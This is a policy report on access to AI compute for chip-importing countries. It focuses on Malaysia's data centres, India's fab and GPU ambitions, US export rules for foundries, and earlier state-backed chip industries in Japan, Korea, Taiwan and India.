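Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), though such totals usually include money that companies have promised but not yet spent. 117 projects have reportedly been approved. In early 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts over the last few years, which would be twice Takshashila Institution's figure for all of India.

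Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI chips in these buildings, and the Malaysian government could not produce one. On 1 December 2026, The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* reported that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, had asked Washington for the names of the companies importing Nvidia's chips and had said that the authorities lacked proper records of the customers.

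Customs data can overstate how much compute a country has. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with large-scale smuggling. Estimating Malaysia's compute by subtracting recorded exports from imports could therefore include more than $3 billion of servers that have already left the country.

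Much of the compute that remains serves foreign users. Patel described Chinese companies renting GPUs abroad and named Malaysia as a notable location for the data centres they used. If chips stopped arriving, these customers would lose compute, and Malaysia would lose construction work, rent, electricity sales and jobs. A Malaysian start-up that rents its GPUs from an American cloud company might be little affected. Malaysia mainly risks losing income, while India increasingly risks losing compute for its own companies.

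Ownership matters more in Malaysia than in India because the November 2026 rule exempts US-headquartered companies. To estimate the rule's damage, a government would first sort the 117 projects by the operator's headquarters and ultimate parent, then check which of them rent to Chinese companies. Malaysia needs better records for both steps.

### What these countries can offer or withhold

An importer can try to reduce its exposure by making Washington value its cooperation. It can easily overstate what it has to offer, because activities on its territory may belong to foreign companies. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records whether a country has the company's headquarters, the production site or both. Swiss companies are linked to nine elements, but only one is located in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements,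 including chip assembly and testing, but its companies are linked to only one. Neither kind of link gives a government control. Malaysia, for example, could close a foreign company's testing plant, but it could not order the company to supply a particular customer.

A fair test of an asset is whether the United States has eased a chip rule or granted access after a country offered or withheld it. By this test, most of the claims made for the eight countries are unproven:

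| Asset | Main holders among the eight | Has it moved US chip policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital and energy | UAE, Saudi Arabia | Probably, for the UAE |
| Market size | India, Indonesia, Brazil | For China; only asserted for these three |
| Minerals | Indonesia, Brazil | For China; only asserted for these two |
| Packaging and testing plants | Malaysia, Singapore | Only asserted |
| Chip design staff | India | Only asserted |

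China provides the best evidence that minerals can give a country bargaining power. *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) puts China's share of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors at about 90%. In November 2025 the United States suspended its extension of Entity List controls to affiliates, as part of a truce in which China suspended new controls on rare earths. None of the eight countries has a comparable hold on any mineral that chipmakers need. Indonesia mines more than half the world's nickel and Brazil has large rare earth reserves, but reserves give a country little leverage without the plants to process them. BIS named both countries in November 2026.

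China's market has also influenced US controls, mostly through Nvidia. According to Takshashila Institution, the Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier rules, in April 2025. It reversed the ban in July after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and trade talks with Beijing. ORF Middle East argues that India, Indonesia and Brazil also have leverage because of their large and growing user bases. But using an American chatbot does not necessarily create orders for chips in the user's own country, and Nvidia has less reason to lobby for a country that buys few. BIS restricted Indonesia and Brazil despite their users. It did not restrict India, but India's market may not be the reason, since BIS cited the risk of diversion to justify its choice of countries. India had also joined Pax Silica, a US-led group that cooperates on supply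 chains for chips, AI and minerals, in February 2026. Takshashila Institution notes that membership does not guarantee any particular volume of chips.

Of the eight countries, the UAE has the strongest claim to bargaining power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) predicts that power will be the main limit on the growth of AI clusters, and the UAE can supply both the power and the money to use it. In May 2025 the UAE and the US government announced a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build and operate with American partners. The US then moved the UAE to a more favourable country group in July 2026. The UAE also accepted US conditions, so it is impossible to tell how much its money and electricity achieved on their own. Saudi Arabia has similar assets and plans for large sites, but its chip orders still need licences. Both countries' assets are also vulnerable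 to war. In April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

Southeast Asia's assets did not prevent new restrictions. Malaysia and Singapore have packaging and testing plants, and Singapore ranks second among 48 economies in an AI competitiveness index described in Asialink's *Asia's different routes to AI advantage and what Australia must learn*. Yet both are among the four countries in the region that face tighter rules, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains. Their terms might have been worse without these assets. The exemption for US-headquartered companies suggests that Washington values data centre sites in Johor, but the benefit goes to the American operators.

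*Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues more broadly that technically capable countries such as India, Singapore and South Korea can gain influence as trusted intermediaries when the great powers cannot verify each other's AI capabilities. This influence may give them a larger part in writing AI rules, but the argument is not evidence that they can get more chips.

India's most distinctive asset is its chip designers. Nearly all of the 25 largest companies that design chips without making them have a design centre there, according to the Takshashila Institution. The government is training more engineers, and Times of Oman's *India to Augment AI Compute Capacity, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that it has equipped 315 universities with chip design software. Losing the design centres would slow American chip companies. But to use the centres as a threat, India would have to stop its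 engineers from working for foreign employers, who own most of the resulting designs. The engineers would lose their jobs immediately, while their employers could move the work elsewhere over time. The centres are more useful as something to offer. For instance, India could make it easier for Nvidia or AMD to expand in Bengaluru in return for a long-term supply agreement.

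## Making AI chips at home: fabrication and design

India is building a fab and also wants to design a chip for a foreign foundry to make. Most of the money goes to the fab, which will not be able to make AI chips. The design project costs less and might produce one, but that chip would be subject to the same US rules as the chips India imports.

### What a government buys when it pays for a fab

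To qualify for support from the India Semiconductor Mission, which runs the country's chip subsidies, a new silicon fab must start at least 40,000 300-millimetre wafers a month and cost at least Rs 20,000 crore (about $2 billion). The company must own the production technology or have a licence for it. The central government pays 40% of the eligible capital cost.

The technology condition matters because a company can buy every machine in a fab and still be unable to make a chip. A wafer goes through hundreds of steps over two or three months, and engineers have to find the right temperature, gas flow or exposure for each step. A process licence gives the buyer settings that already work in another fab. Tata Electronics, which is building India's first commercial silicon fab at Dholera in Gujarat, licensed its process from the Taiwanese foundry Powerchip. Its engineers will still have to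 make those settings work on their own machines.

They will judge their progress mainly by yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model assumes that defects fall on the wafer at random:

yield = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

In a well-run fab with 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 95% of 0.5 cm² controller chips would work, compared with 44% of chips the size of Nvidia's H100 (8.14 cm²). In a new fab with five times as many defects, 78% of the small chips would still work, but fewer than 2% of the large ones would. A new fab should therefore start with small chips even if it has the machines for large ones.

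A fab also needs very pure water, chemicals and gases, and a constant power supply, since a short interruption can ruin the wafers being processed. *Semicon 2.0* (2026), an editorial in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer, expresses doubt that many Indian sites can yet guarantee the power and water, and notes that fabs depend on imported gases and machinery. Tata has been signing up suppliers to fill these gaps. Evertiq's *Tata Electronics, Kelington to advance development of Dholera Fab* (2026) reports its agreement with Kelington, a Malaysian company that builds gas and chemical systems for fabs.

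The last requirement is orders. Tata will spend Rs 91,000 crore on Dholera, according to the newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026), or about $9.4 billion at the mid-2026 exchange rate. Chipmakers commonly write off their equipment over about five years, which would make the capital cost roughly $1.9 billion a year. IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026) gives the planned output as 50,000 wafers a month, or 600,000 a year. At full output the capital cost per wafer is:

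$1,900,000,000 ÷ 600,000 ≈ $3,200

A finished 28-nanometre wafer sells for roughly $3,000, so without subsidies Tata would lose money even with a full fab, before paying for staff, materials or power. If the fab ran half full, the capital cost per wafer would double. Under India's first chip programme, the central government and Gujarat together cover about 70% of the cost, leaving Tata to pay about $950 a wafer at full output. The fab could be viable at that cost, but only if it finds customers. Semicon 2.0, the programme's second phase, cuts the central government's share from 50% to 40%, so the owner of the next fab will carry more of the risk.

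### Why a new fab still needs foreign tools

Most of Dholera's capital cost is for machines that no Indian company makes. ASML is supporting the fab as a partner, and the other main toolmakers are American (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) or Japanese (Tokyo Electron). The machines need spare parts, software updates and visits from the makers' engineers for as long as they run. When the US restricted work for advanced Chinese fabs in October 2022, American toolmakers pulled their staff out of a large Chinese memory plant within days.

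Two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction to some chipmaking tools that foreign companies make outside the United States. India was not a target, and nobody has proposed keeping 28-nanometre tools from it. But an Indian fab would only move the country's dependence to an earlier stage of production. If shipments stopped, the fab could run for a while on its stock of parts, whereas a data centre operator waiting for new GPUs would get none.

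Semicon 2.0 tries to reduce this dependence, starting with simpler inputs. India Semiconductor Mission's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Ecosystem* offers support for equipment research, semiconductor-grade raw materials, and the assembly of new or refurbished machines. This is a sensible place to start because gases and machine parts are far easier to make than the lithography machines that print the circuits, which India would still have to import.

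### India's programme so far

India set up its first chip programme in December 2021, with a budget of Rs 760 billion. By July 2026 it had approved 12 projects worth more than Rs 1.64 trillion (about $17 billion). The government statement *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0* (PMIndia) lists them as one silicon fab, one fab for silicon carbide (used in power electronics), one plant for micro-LED displays, and nine packaging units.

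Three-quarters of the projects are therefore for packaging, but Dholera alone accounts for about 55% of the money. Six of the other projects together make up about 5%. The cabinet approved four of these in one decision, for a combined Rs 4,600 crore, and PMIndia's *Cabinet approves two more semiconductor manufacturing units* puts the other two, the display plant and a packaging unit, at about Rs 3,936 crore. Of the three plants to which India committed $15 billion in February 2024, only one is a fab, and the other two package chips.

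Packaging plants are quicker to build, and they have come first. Micron, Kaynes and CG Semi had started commercial production by July 2026, and by September five plants were in production, according to Hindustan Times' *PM says India-made chips have started reaching world* (2026). The electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, expects the first wafer from the Dholera plant in 2028, according to Hindustan Times' *India's first wafer from Dholera semiconductor plant likely in 2028* (2026). Ramping up to 50,000 wafers a month from there could easily take another year or two.

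The government gives the programme's starting range as 28 to 110 nanometres. Tata has emphasised the 28-nanometre end, but Hsiao (2026), in *Tata's India chip debut reportedly to lean on 90nm*, reports that the fab will begin at 90 nanometres, a process that leading chipmakers introduced more than 20 years ago. Given how yield works, that is probably the right choice for a company that has never run a fab, but it leaves Dholera far from the 3 to 5 nanometres of current AI chips.

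India's cabinet approved Semicon 2.0 on 15 July 2026 with Rs 1,27,500 crore, or $13.23 billion according to W.Media's *India approves US$ 13.23 billion for Semicon 2.0 scheme* (2026). The scheme covers chip design, machines and materials, more fabs, packaging, research and training. As part of the research, the government wants to develop more advanced nodes with leading centres in India and abroad. The government has given no date for a fab that could make AI chips.

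### The cost of reaching the leading edge

TSMC spent about $41 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, and in January 2026 it told investors to expect $52 to 56 billion for 2026. The entire budget of India's Semicon 2.0 would have covered about four months of TSMC's 2025 spending, though that budget is a subsidy that companies are supposed to add to. ThePrint reported that the government expects the scheme to attract about Rs 4 lakh crore of investment in all. That is about $41 billion spread over several years, roughly what TSMC spent in 2025 alone.

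TSMC was also adding to what it already had, so Japan's Rapidus, the best-funded attempt outside China, is a better guide to the cost of starting from behind. When eight Japanese companies founded it in 2022, the country's most advanced logic fabs were making 40-nanometre chips, and Rapidus proposed to go straight to 2 nanometres. It obtained the process from IBM, installed an ASML EUV machine in Hokkaido in December 2024, and showed working test transistors in July 2025. It aims to begin mass production in 2027.

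| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Dholera fab, all sources | About $9.4 billion | Construction |
| Semicon 2.0, government budget | $13.2 billion | Up to six years of support per project |
| Rapidus, planned Japanese government support | About $19 billion | To fiscal 2027 |
| Rapidus, the company's estimate of its total needs | About $45 billion | To fiscal 2031 |
| TSMC, capital spending | About $41 billion | 2025 alone |

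Private investors have been much more cautious about Rapidus than the Japanese government has. The founding companies put in only ¥7.3 billion, about $50 million. Around 30 companies added roughly ¥170 billion in early 2026, but private money still equaled only about 6% of the planned public support. Investors have good reason to hesitate, because Rapidus has to reach a competitive yield and then persuade chip designers to move work away from TSMC, and its test transistors don't show that it can do either.

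Japan also started with advantages that none of the eight importers has. Its companies make chipmaking tools, silicon wafers and the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography, and its engineers have run fabs for decades. If Rapidus succeeds, it will show that a rich country with that industrial base can return to making leading-edge chips in about five years by spending heavily, but that would be weak evidence that Brazil or Indonesia could do the same. If it fails despite about $19 billion of public money, India would have a strong reason not to try the same thing with less.

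### How many wafers India's AI chips would need

Suppose India did have a leading-edge fab and wanted to use it to make 45,000 large AI chips, the highest figure reported for the IndiaAI Mission's stock of GPUs. A rough estimate of the wafers needs three assumptions:

- **Die size:** 814 square millimetres, the size of the H100's logic die. About 63 whole dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer.
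- **Yield:** 60%. The formula above gives 44% for a good fab, but designers can rescue many faulty dies by switching off the broken parts. Nvidia sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 processing blocks in use.
- **Dies per chip:** one, as in the H100.

The fab would then need:

45,000 ÷ (63 × 0.60) ≈ 1,190 wafers

Dholera's planned output is 50,000 wafers a month. A fab of that size could process the wafers for India's entire public stock of GPUs in about 17 hours of full production. With a yield of only 20%, the job would still take just over two days. If the GPUs were Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which use two large dies each, the original estimate would double to about a day and a half. Processing the wafers for the 450,000 Blackwell GPUs planned for Reliance's Jamnagar site would take about two weeks.

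Such a fab would sit idle for most of the year if it made only India's AI chips. It could make nearly 23 million working H100-sized dies a year, while Stanford HAI estimated that all the AI compute in the world was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s. To stay full, the fab would also need orders from foreign AI chip designers and from companies that now use TSMC to make phone and PC processors. Building a smaller fab would help only partly, because developing a process costs the same however few wafers the fab makes.

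Security of supply could still justify some idle capacity, much as governments pay for power stations that seldom run. But even with an expensive, half-empty fab, India would depend on three companies for imported high-bandwidth memory, and it would need a kind of advanced packaging that its new plants do not yet offer.

The fab at Dholera could not make chips like Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. When Nvidia last made large GPUs at 28 nanometres, in about 2015, it fitted about 13 million transistors on each square millimetre. At that density, an H100 would cover about 6,000 square millimetres, seven times the largest area that a lithography machine can print as a single die. At 90 nanometres, where Dholera is expected to begin, one H100 would take up four-fifths of a wafer. A designer could split the work among many small chips, but they would use far more electricity per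 calculation than an H100, and electricity is a large part of a data centre's costs.

### Designing at home, manufacturing abroad

A country that designs its own AI chip can leave all of this to TSMC or Samsung, as Nvidia does with TSMC. India now wants to design one. On 4 November 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the electronics ministry, said the government would aim for an Indian GPU under the new phase of the chip programme. *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* (Tom's Hardware) quotes him as saying it "will require approximately 24 months".

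That would mean late 2028. Manufacturing alone takes about 16 weeks, and a serious fault in the first version means going through the foundry again. The team therefore has perhaps 18 months to design and check its GPU. A working prototype in that time seems possible, especially if the designers buy ready-made blocks for memory and networking, but it would be surprising if companies were already installing the chip by the thousand.

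India has processors to build on. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras designed the Shakti family, and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government laboratory, designed Vega. Both use RISC-V, an open instruction set (the basic commands that a processor understands), so no company can withdraw India's right to use it. But Shakti and Vega are general-purpose processors, which carry out varied instructions a few at a time. A GPU needs thousands of arithmetic units working at once and enough fast memory to keep them supplied with data. The Shakti and Vega teams have useful experience, and small cores like theirs could manage other parts of an AI chip, but most of the GPU would need a new design.

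C-DAC has also developed Rudra, a server for AI work, and IANS names three Indian companies that make servers. Servers assembled in India still need a licence-free supply of imported GPUs, so they do not show progress in making chips.

The government's earlier design subsidies were far too small for a GPU. Under the first programme, the main design subsidy was capped at Rs 15 crore (about $1.6 million) per project, while industry estimates for designing a 5-nanometre chip run to several hundred million dollars. If an Indian GPU cost $500 million to design, that would add about $11,000 to the price of each chip over a run of 45,000, or $500 over a run of a million. Designing a GPU therefore also requires a big market, though it would cost a small fraction of what a leading-edge fab would.

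#### The software problem

A fast chip is of little use to AI developers without software. They usually write their models in a framework such as PyTorch, which breaks each model into mathematical operations. For each operation, somebody has to write code that runs efficiently on a particular chip. Nvidia has been building this code for its own chips, under the name CUDA, since 2006, and thousands of outside programmers have added to it. A researcher who rents an H100 can usually run a newly published model the same day. On a new Indian GPU, the same model might run slowly or fail because nobody has yet written efficient code for one of its operations.

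The work of writing software for AI chips never ends, because researchers keep inventing new kinds of models. AMD has fast chips and far more money than any Indian start-up, yet it took years to make its software a workable alternative to Nvidia's. AI can now write much of this code, which should help newcomers, though Nvidia's programmers have the same tools.

The problem is smaller for running finished models than for training new ones. A company that serves one popular model to millions of people can justify adapting it to an unfamiliar chip, because it does the work only once. An Indian GPU would therefore have its best chance in government services that run a few known models, perhaps in Indian languages, with the state as the first customer. The government cannot assume much demand beyond that. Researchers and start-ups already leave much of India's subsidised H100 capacity unused,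 and they would want a very low price to put up with a slower chip and weaker software.

#### What South Korea's chip designers have managed

South Korea has the best conditions for such a project of any country outside the United States and China. FuriosaAI, founded in 2017, and Rebellions, founded in 2020, are Korean firms that design AI chips, mainly for running models rather than training them. Samsung and SK Hynix supply high-bandwidth memory, Samsung also runs an advanced foundry, and large Korean companies are willing to try the two firms' chips.

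They have produced good chips. FuriosaAI unveiled its second chip, which TSMC makes on its 5-nanometre process, in 2024, and LG's AI laboratory adopted it the next year after several months of tests. Meta reportedly offered $800 million for FuriosaAI, which turned it down. But the chip took FuriosaAI seven years to develop, and the first mass-produced batch, in January 2026, was only about 4,000 cards. A few months earlier, Nvidia had agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs.

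South Korea has excellent chip companies but still buys nearly all its AI compute from Nvidia. Korean designers have given their customers a second choice for some tasks, which has commercial value and might matter in an emergency. India has many more chip engineers than South Korea, but most of them work on parts of foreign companies' products, and the country has no memory maker or advanced foundry. Judging by South Korea's experience, 24 months looks very short.

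### The Foundry Due Diligence Rule

An Indian company that finishes its design must then find a foundry willing to make the chip, and US rules apply to the foundry. BIS found that some designers were understating the power of their chips to get controlled products made for China. The foundry often could not tell, because its contract might forbid it from studying the customer's design, or another company might later combine several modest dies into one powerful chip. In 2024 analysts found TSMC-made dies in AI processors from Huawei, which was not allowed to order them.

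In January 2025 BIS responded with what lawyers call the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) tells foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at 16/14 nanometres or below is a data centre AI chip, with all the licence requirements that follow. The presumption covers even a phone processor. A foundry can overcome it in three ways:

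1. The designer is one that BIS has approved, or one that counts as "authorized" because of where it is based.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other arms-embargoed countries, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
3. A packaging company on BIS's approved list does the packaging and confirms the same thing.

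The foundry calculates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the density the process allows. At 7 nanometres, the density is about 91 million transistors per square millimetre, so a 300-square-millimetre die counts as 27 billion transistors and passes, while a 350-square-millimetre die counts as 32 billion and fails.

The transistor limits help designers of phone, network and car chips, but not designers of competitive AI chips, which will normally exceed the limit and also use high-bandwidth memory. Only the first route is useful for an Indian GPU.

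BIS's original list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, but none from the eight importing countries. A designer not on the list can still qualify as "authorized" if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in country groups A:1 or A:5, has no Chinese parent, and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS. India is in A:5, so Indian designers can qualify this way.

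That status is temporary. Its terms were due to change in April 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. From then on, a designer keeps the status only if it has applied for full approval, and only for 180 days after applying. An Indian company that applied on 31 December would be covered until the end of June 2027, well over a year before the government wants its GPU, and would need BIS's approval to keep the status after that.

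A company could win approval before it has finished a chip, because BIS considers applicants with "credible plans" to design one. BIS looks at the company's compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion, and its home country's export controls. Indian companies should do fairly well on the last point because India belongs to three of the four main export control regimes. A new company without a record would find the other two harder to satisfy.

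#### How the November 2026 rule narrows the routes

The November 2026 rule removes the second and third routes for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in the five countries it names or in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. These designers can now overcome the presumption only by being approved as designers. The Korean trade journalist 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that the rule is meant to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia to order dies just under the transistor limit.

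The change mostly affects ordinary chips, because the transistor routes were never much use for large AI chips. The Malaysian company SkyeChip, for example, announced a 7-nanometre processor in 2025 for running AI in devices such as cameras and machines. Such a chip would be far too small for a data centre, yet a foundry must now treat it as a data centre chip unless BIS approves the designer. The original list of approved packaging companies includes KESM Industries of Malaysia and HT Micron of Brazil. BIS trusts these two companies to count the transistors in other countries' chips, but designers in Malaysia and Brazil can no longer rely on those counts.

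Foundries and packagers lose business as well. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, and 이 reports concern that these six will lose orders from small South-East Asian designers. A foundry with plenty of customers may turn such designers away to avoid the paperwork.

Indian designers keep all three routes. Even if none applies, TSMC could apparently ship an Indian GPU straight to Hyderabad without a licence, because the presumption only makes a chip count as controlled, and India is not on the list of destinations for which controlled chips need a licence. Sending the same dies to Malaysia for packaging could require one. No Indian packaging company was on the original approved list, so India's new plants may need BIS's approval before they can vouch for advanced chips from designers who are not approved themselves.

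All of this depends on India's current status with BIS. If BIS added India to the list of named countries, Indian chip designers would lose two of their three routes. A home-grown GPU would protect India against high prices or a shortage at Nvidia, but it would offer very little protection against a change in US policy because it would still be under US jurisdiction.

### The case for mature-node fabs

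Dholera makes more sense as a supplier of chips for cars, power equipment, telecoms and weapons. Most of these chips work well at 28 nanometres or above, and a shortage of them can stop a factory. Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, expected to make only about 40% of its normal output in September 2021 because it could not get enough electronic parts. In October 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, and China responded by blocking exports from the company's Chinese plant. Honda and other carmakers had to cut production because they ran short of chips that cost a few cents each.

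In that case the pressure came from China, and a fab in Gujarat could help against it even though it can do nothing about US controls on GPUs. The demand also fits the size of the fab much better. India makes about five million passenger cars a year. Suppose each used 50 logic chips of 50 square millimetres, and that 90% of the chips worked. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 1,300 chips of that size, so the cars would need:

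250,000,000 ÷ (1,300 × 0.90) ≈ 214,000 wafers

That is more than a third of Dholera's planned annual output, compared with 0.2% for the 45,000 AI chips. The number of chips per car is a guess, but even if it is wrong by half, the cars' share would still be far larger than the AI chips'.

Defence is a weaker commercial argument but a stronger political one. Armed forces and space agencies buy too few chips to fill a fab, but they want to know exactly who made their chips and be able to order more during a war. They also keep the same designs in use for decades, so old process nodes suit them. A government laboratory in Mohali, which grew out of India's fab of the 1980s, already makes processors for space launches on a 180-nanometre process. Dholera could give military customers newer technology and more capacity, with commercial orders paying for most of the plant.

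The difficulty is winning commercial orders. Chinese foundries have been adding mature-node capacity quickly, with heavy state support, and can afford to sell cheaply. Indian carmakers do not usually choose the fab. They buy parts from suppliers, who buy chips from companies such as Infineon, NXP and Renesas, and testing a new source for use in cars can take two years or more. Tata will therefore have to win over those chip companies, and India may have to offer them a reason beyond price, such as preference in public purchasing or a rule on the origin of chips in sensitive equipment.

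A mature-node fab would also train engineers. Those who learn to raise yields at 90 nanometres can move on to 28, and some could later work on more advanced processes. Vaishnaw describes the programme as a 20-year roadmap, which is a more realistic timescale than 24 months. For the next several years, though, the government will have to get the compute for India's AI companies from abroad.

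## What earlier state-backed chip industries achieved

Several governments tried to build chip industries before India's current programme, and a few succeeded. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all started behind the United States and went on to make some of the world's most advanced chips. India and Brazil began at roughly the same time as South Korea and Taiwan, but neither got that far. Malaysia packaged chips made in other countries and became a large exporter of them. A 5-micron (5,000-nanometre) process was current in the mid-1970s, and the leaders had reached 0.8 microns (800 nanometres) by the end of the 1980s.

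### Japan: five rivals and one laboratory

Japanese companies already made computers and memory chips in the mid-1970s, but they feared IBM. Okuyama, president of the Japanese chip company Floadia, recalls that they had just developed a 4-kilobit memory chip and were starting on a 16-kilobit one. In 1974 they learned that IBM was planning a new mainframe and expected it to use 1-megabit chips by about 1980. Japanese firms needed around three years for each fourfold increase, so they would have reached 1 megabit in 1988. IBM dropped the plan in 1975, but the Japanese government went ahead with its response.

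That response was the VLSI project (for "very large-scale integration"), which ran for four fiscal years from 1976. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba took part. According to METI, Japan's trade and industry ministry, the project cost about 73 billion yen, of which the government paid 29 billion (roughly $115 million at the time). The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The LSI Joint Research Laboratory and the Power of Cooperation* describes how the five companies and a government institute sent researchers to a single laboratory. The researchers worked on problems all the companies shared, such as how to print finer circuits, while the companies continued to compete over products.

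METI credits the project with the best chipmaking technology of its day and with the rise in Japan's share of the world chip market from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988. The project can have caused only part of that rise, because the five companies had been making chips for years and were investing heavily themselves, and a stronger yen inflated their dollar sales after 1985. Government subsidies were no more than 0.5% of the companies' sales, according to METI. The project probably saved five capable firms from each paying for the same research, which is much easier than creating an industry.

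Japan's lead in chips did not last either. Its share of the global market had fallen to about a tenth by 2019, and its government now has to fund the chipmaker Rapidus to get back to the leading edge.

### South Korea: Samsung's bet on memory

South Korea started much further behind. *Embedded Autonomy* (Evans, 1995) describes how Motorola, Fairchild and other American companies had packaged chips there since the 1960s to save on wages. None of them built a fab there. Korean companies could make little more than watch chips until Samsung decided in 1983 to enter the memory market. It licensed the design of a 64-kilobit chip from Micron, then a small American company short of cash, and had a working version within the year, about four years after the leaders.

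Samsung and the other chaebol (large family-controlled conglomerates) then spent between $250 million and $600 million a year on fabs from 1984 to 1988, and more than $1.5 billion in 1989. The government's best-known contribution was a project to develop 4-megabit memory chips. A state research institute, ETRI, brought the companies' teams together every month to compare progress without giving away secrets, and released cheap loans as each team advanced. Samsung announced in November 1989 that it was producing 4-megabit chips, six months after Japanese companies started shipping theirs. By the early 1990s, Samsung was the world's third-largest maker of memory chips.

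Estimates of the government's loans for the project range from $30 million to $200 million. Even the highest figure is at most about 7% of what the chaebol spent on fabs from 1984 to 1989. But the state's role was larger than this share suggests, because state-controlled banks had been lending to the chaebol on easy terms since the 1960s. Samsung could afford to lose money on chips for years because it was already rich.

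Korea was also lucky. American anger at Japan's chip industry had been growing since the VLSI project. Gresser (1980), in a study for the US Congress, recalled that a trade war had seemed imminent in 1978. In 1986 the US government got Japan to agree to restrict cheap exports. Memory prices rose, and Korean companies gained customers in the United States. Evans notes that some people think the agreement saved them from disaster.

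### Taiwan: 40 years from a licence to the lead

In 1976 a Taiwanese government laboratory, part of the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), licensed a 7-micron process from the American company RCA. The process was already old and RCA was leaving the chip business, so it had little to fear from a new competitor. ITRI sent several dozen engineers to RCA's plants to learn every step from design to testing. They had a pilot fab running in Taiwan by late 1977, and the project cost the government a little over $10 million.

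ITRI then moved the technology and many of the people into companies. United Microelectronics (UMC) was spun off from the institute in 1980. TSMC followed in 1987 under Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, and began production in a fab that ITRI had built. The government supplied about 48% of TSMC's capital. The Dutch company Philips paid $58 million for 27.5%, which implies a total of about $210 million. Philips also contributed technology and the protection of its patents. The government had to press Taiwanese businesses to put up the rest of the capital.

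TSMC was about two generations behind the leaders when it opened. It made up for that by manufacturing only other companies' designs, so customers did not have to worry that it would compete with them. American companies that could not afford their own fabs sent it their orders, and its engineers learned from each new customer's demands. It took the lead in manufacturing only around 2018, more than 40 years after the RCA licence.

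*Semiconductor Industry Development in Taiwan and the Philippines* (2026) draws on this history to recommend that poorer countries encourage engineers to move between home and foreign industries, plan industrial clusters, and use geopolitical rivalry to win concessions such as technology transfer. India is better placed than the Philippines to use rivalry this way, but Taiwan got its first manufacturing process from a company that was willing to sell it.

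### India: a good laboratory and a poor business

India's cabinet approved a state chipmaker, Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL), the same year Taiwan signed with RCA. According to ThePrint's *Indira Gandhi, Zail Singh and a fire in Mohali*, Madras was the better site on technical grounds, but the Punjab politician Zail Singh persuaded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to put the plant in Mohali. She lost the 1977 election, and the project stalled until she returned to office in 1980. By then the estimated cost had risen from Rs 16 crore to Rs 55 crore, about $70 million.

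SCL needed a foreign partner as much as Taiwan had. Hitachi asked for $10 million plus a 5% royalty for ten years, and would not share telecoms chips. American Microsystems (AMI), a Californian company, offered access to about 100 designs and agreed terms in two days. The US government issued AMI's export licence in November 1980. According to NTI's *Semiconductor Complex Limited (SCL)*, production began in 1984 with a 5-micron process, when leading chipmakers were at about 1.5 microns.

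SCL's engineers closed most of that gap. By 1989 they had developed a 1.2-micron process, one generation behind the leaders' 0.8. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *India's Chip War* describes SCL's technology as "never leading, but it was not that bad either". Evans, judging SCL as a business, calls it a disaster because it was far too small for an industry in which costs fall as a company's total output grows. He cites an estimate that, to be competitive in 1987, a company had to make about ten times as many units of a single chip as India made of all chips combined. The only product SCL made in quantity was a chip for watches.

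On the night of 7 February 1989, a fire destroyed SCL's fab and research area. Three weeks later the science minister, K. R. Narayanan, told the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, that the damage came to about Rs 60 crore and that he did not think the building had automatic sprinklers. He also said the inquiry had found no reason to suspect sabotage, although it was still waiting for tests on the ash (Rajya Sabha, 1989). No public finding settled the cause, and some people in government continued to suspect arson.

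Narayanan expected a more modern plant to open within 15 to 18 months and cost $50 to $55 million, but it took almost nine years. The cabinet approved Rs 180 crore in 1990, the budget eventually grew to Rs 332 crore, and commercial production resumed only in 1998. By then the leading chipmakers had reached 0.25 microns while SCL was working on 0.8 microns, so SCL had gone from one generation behind to three.

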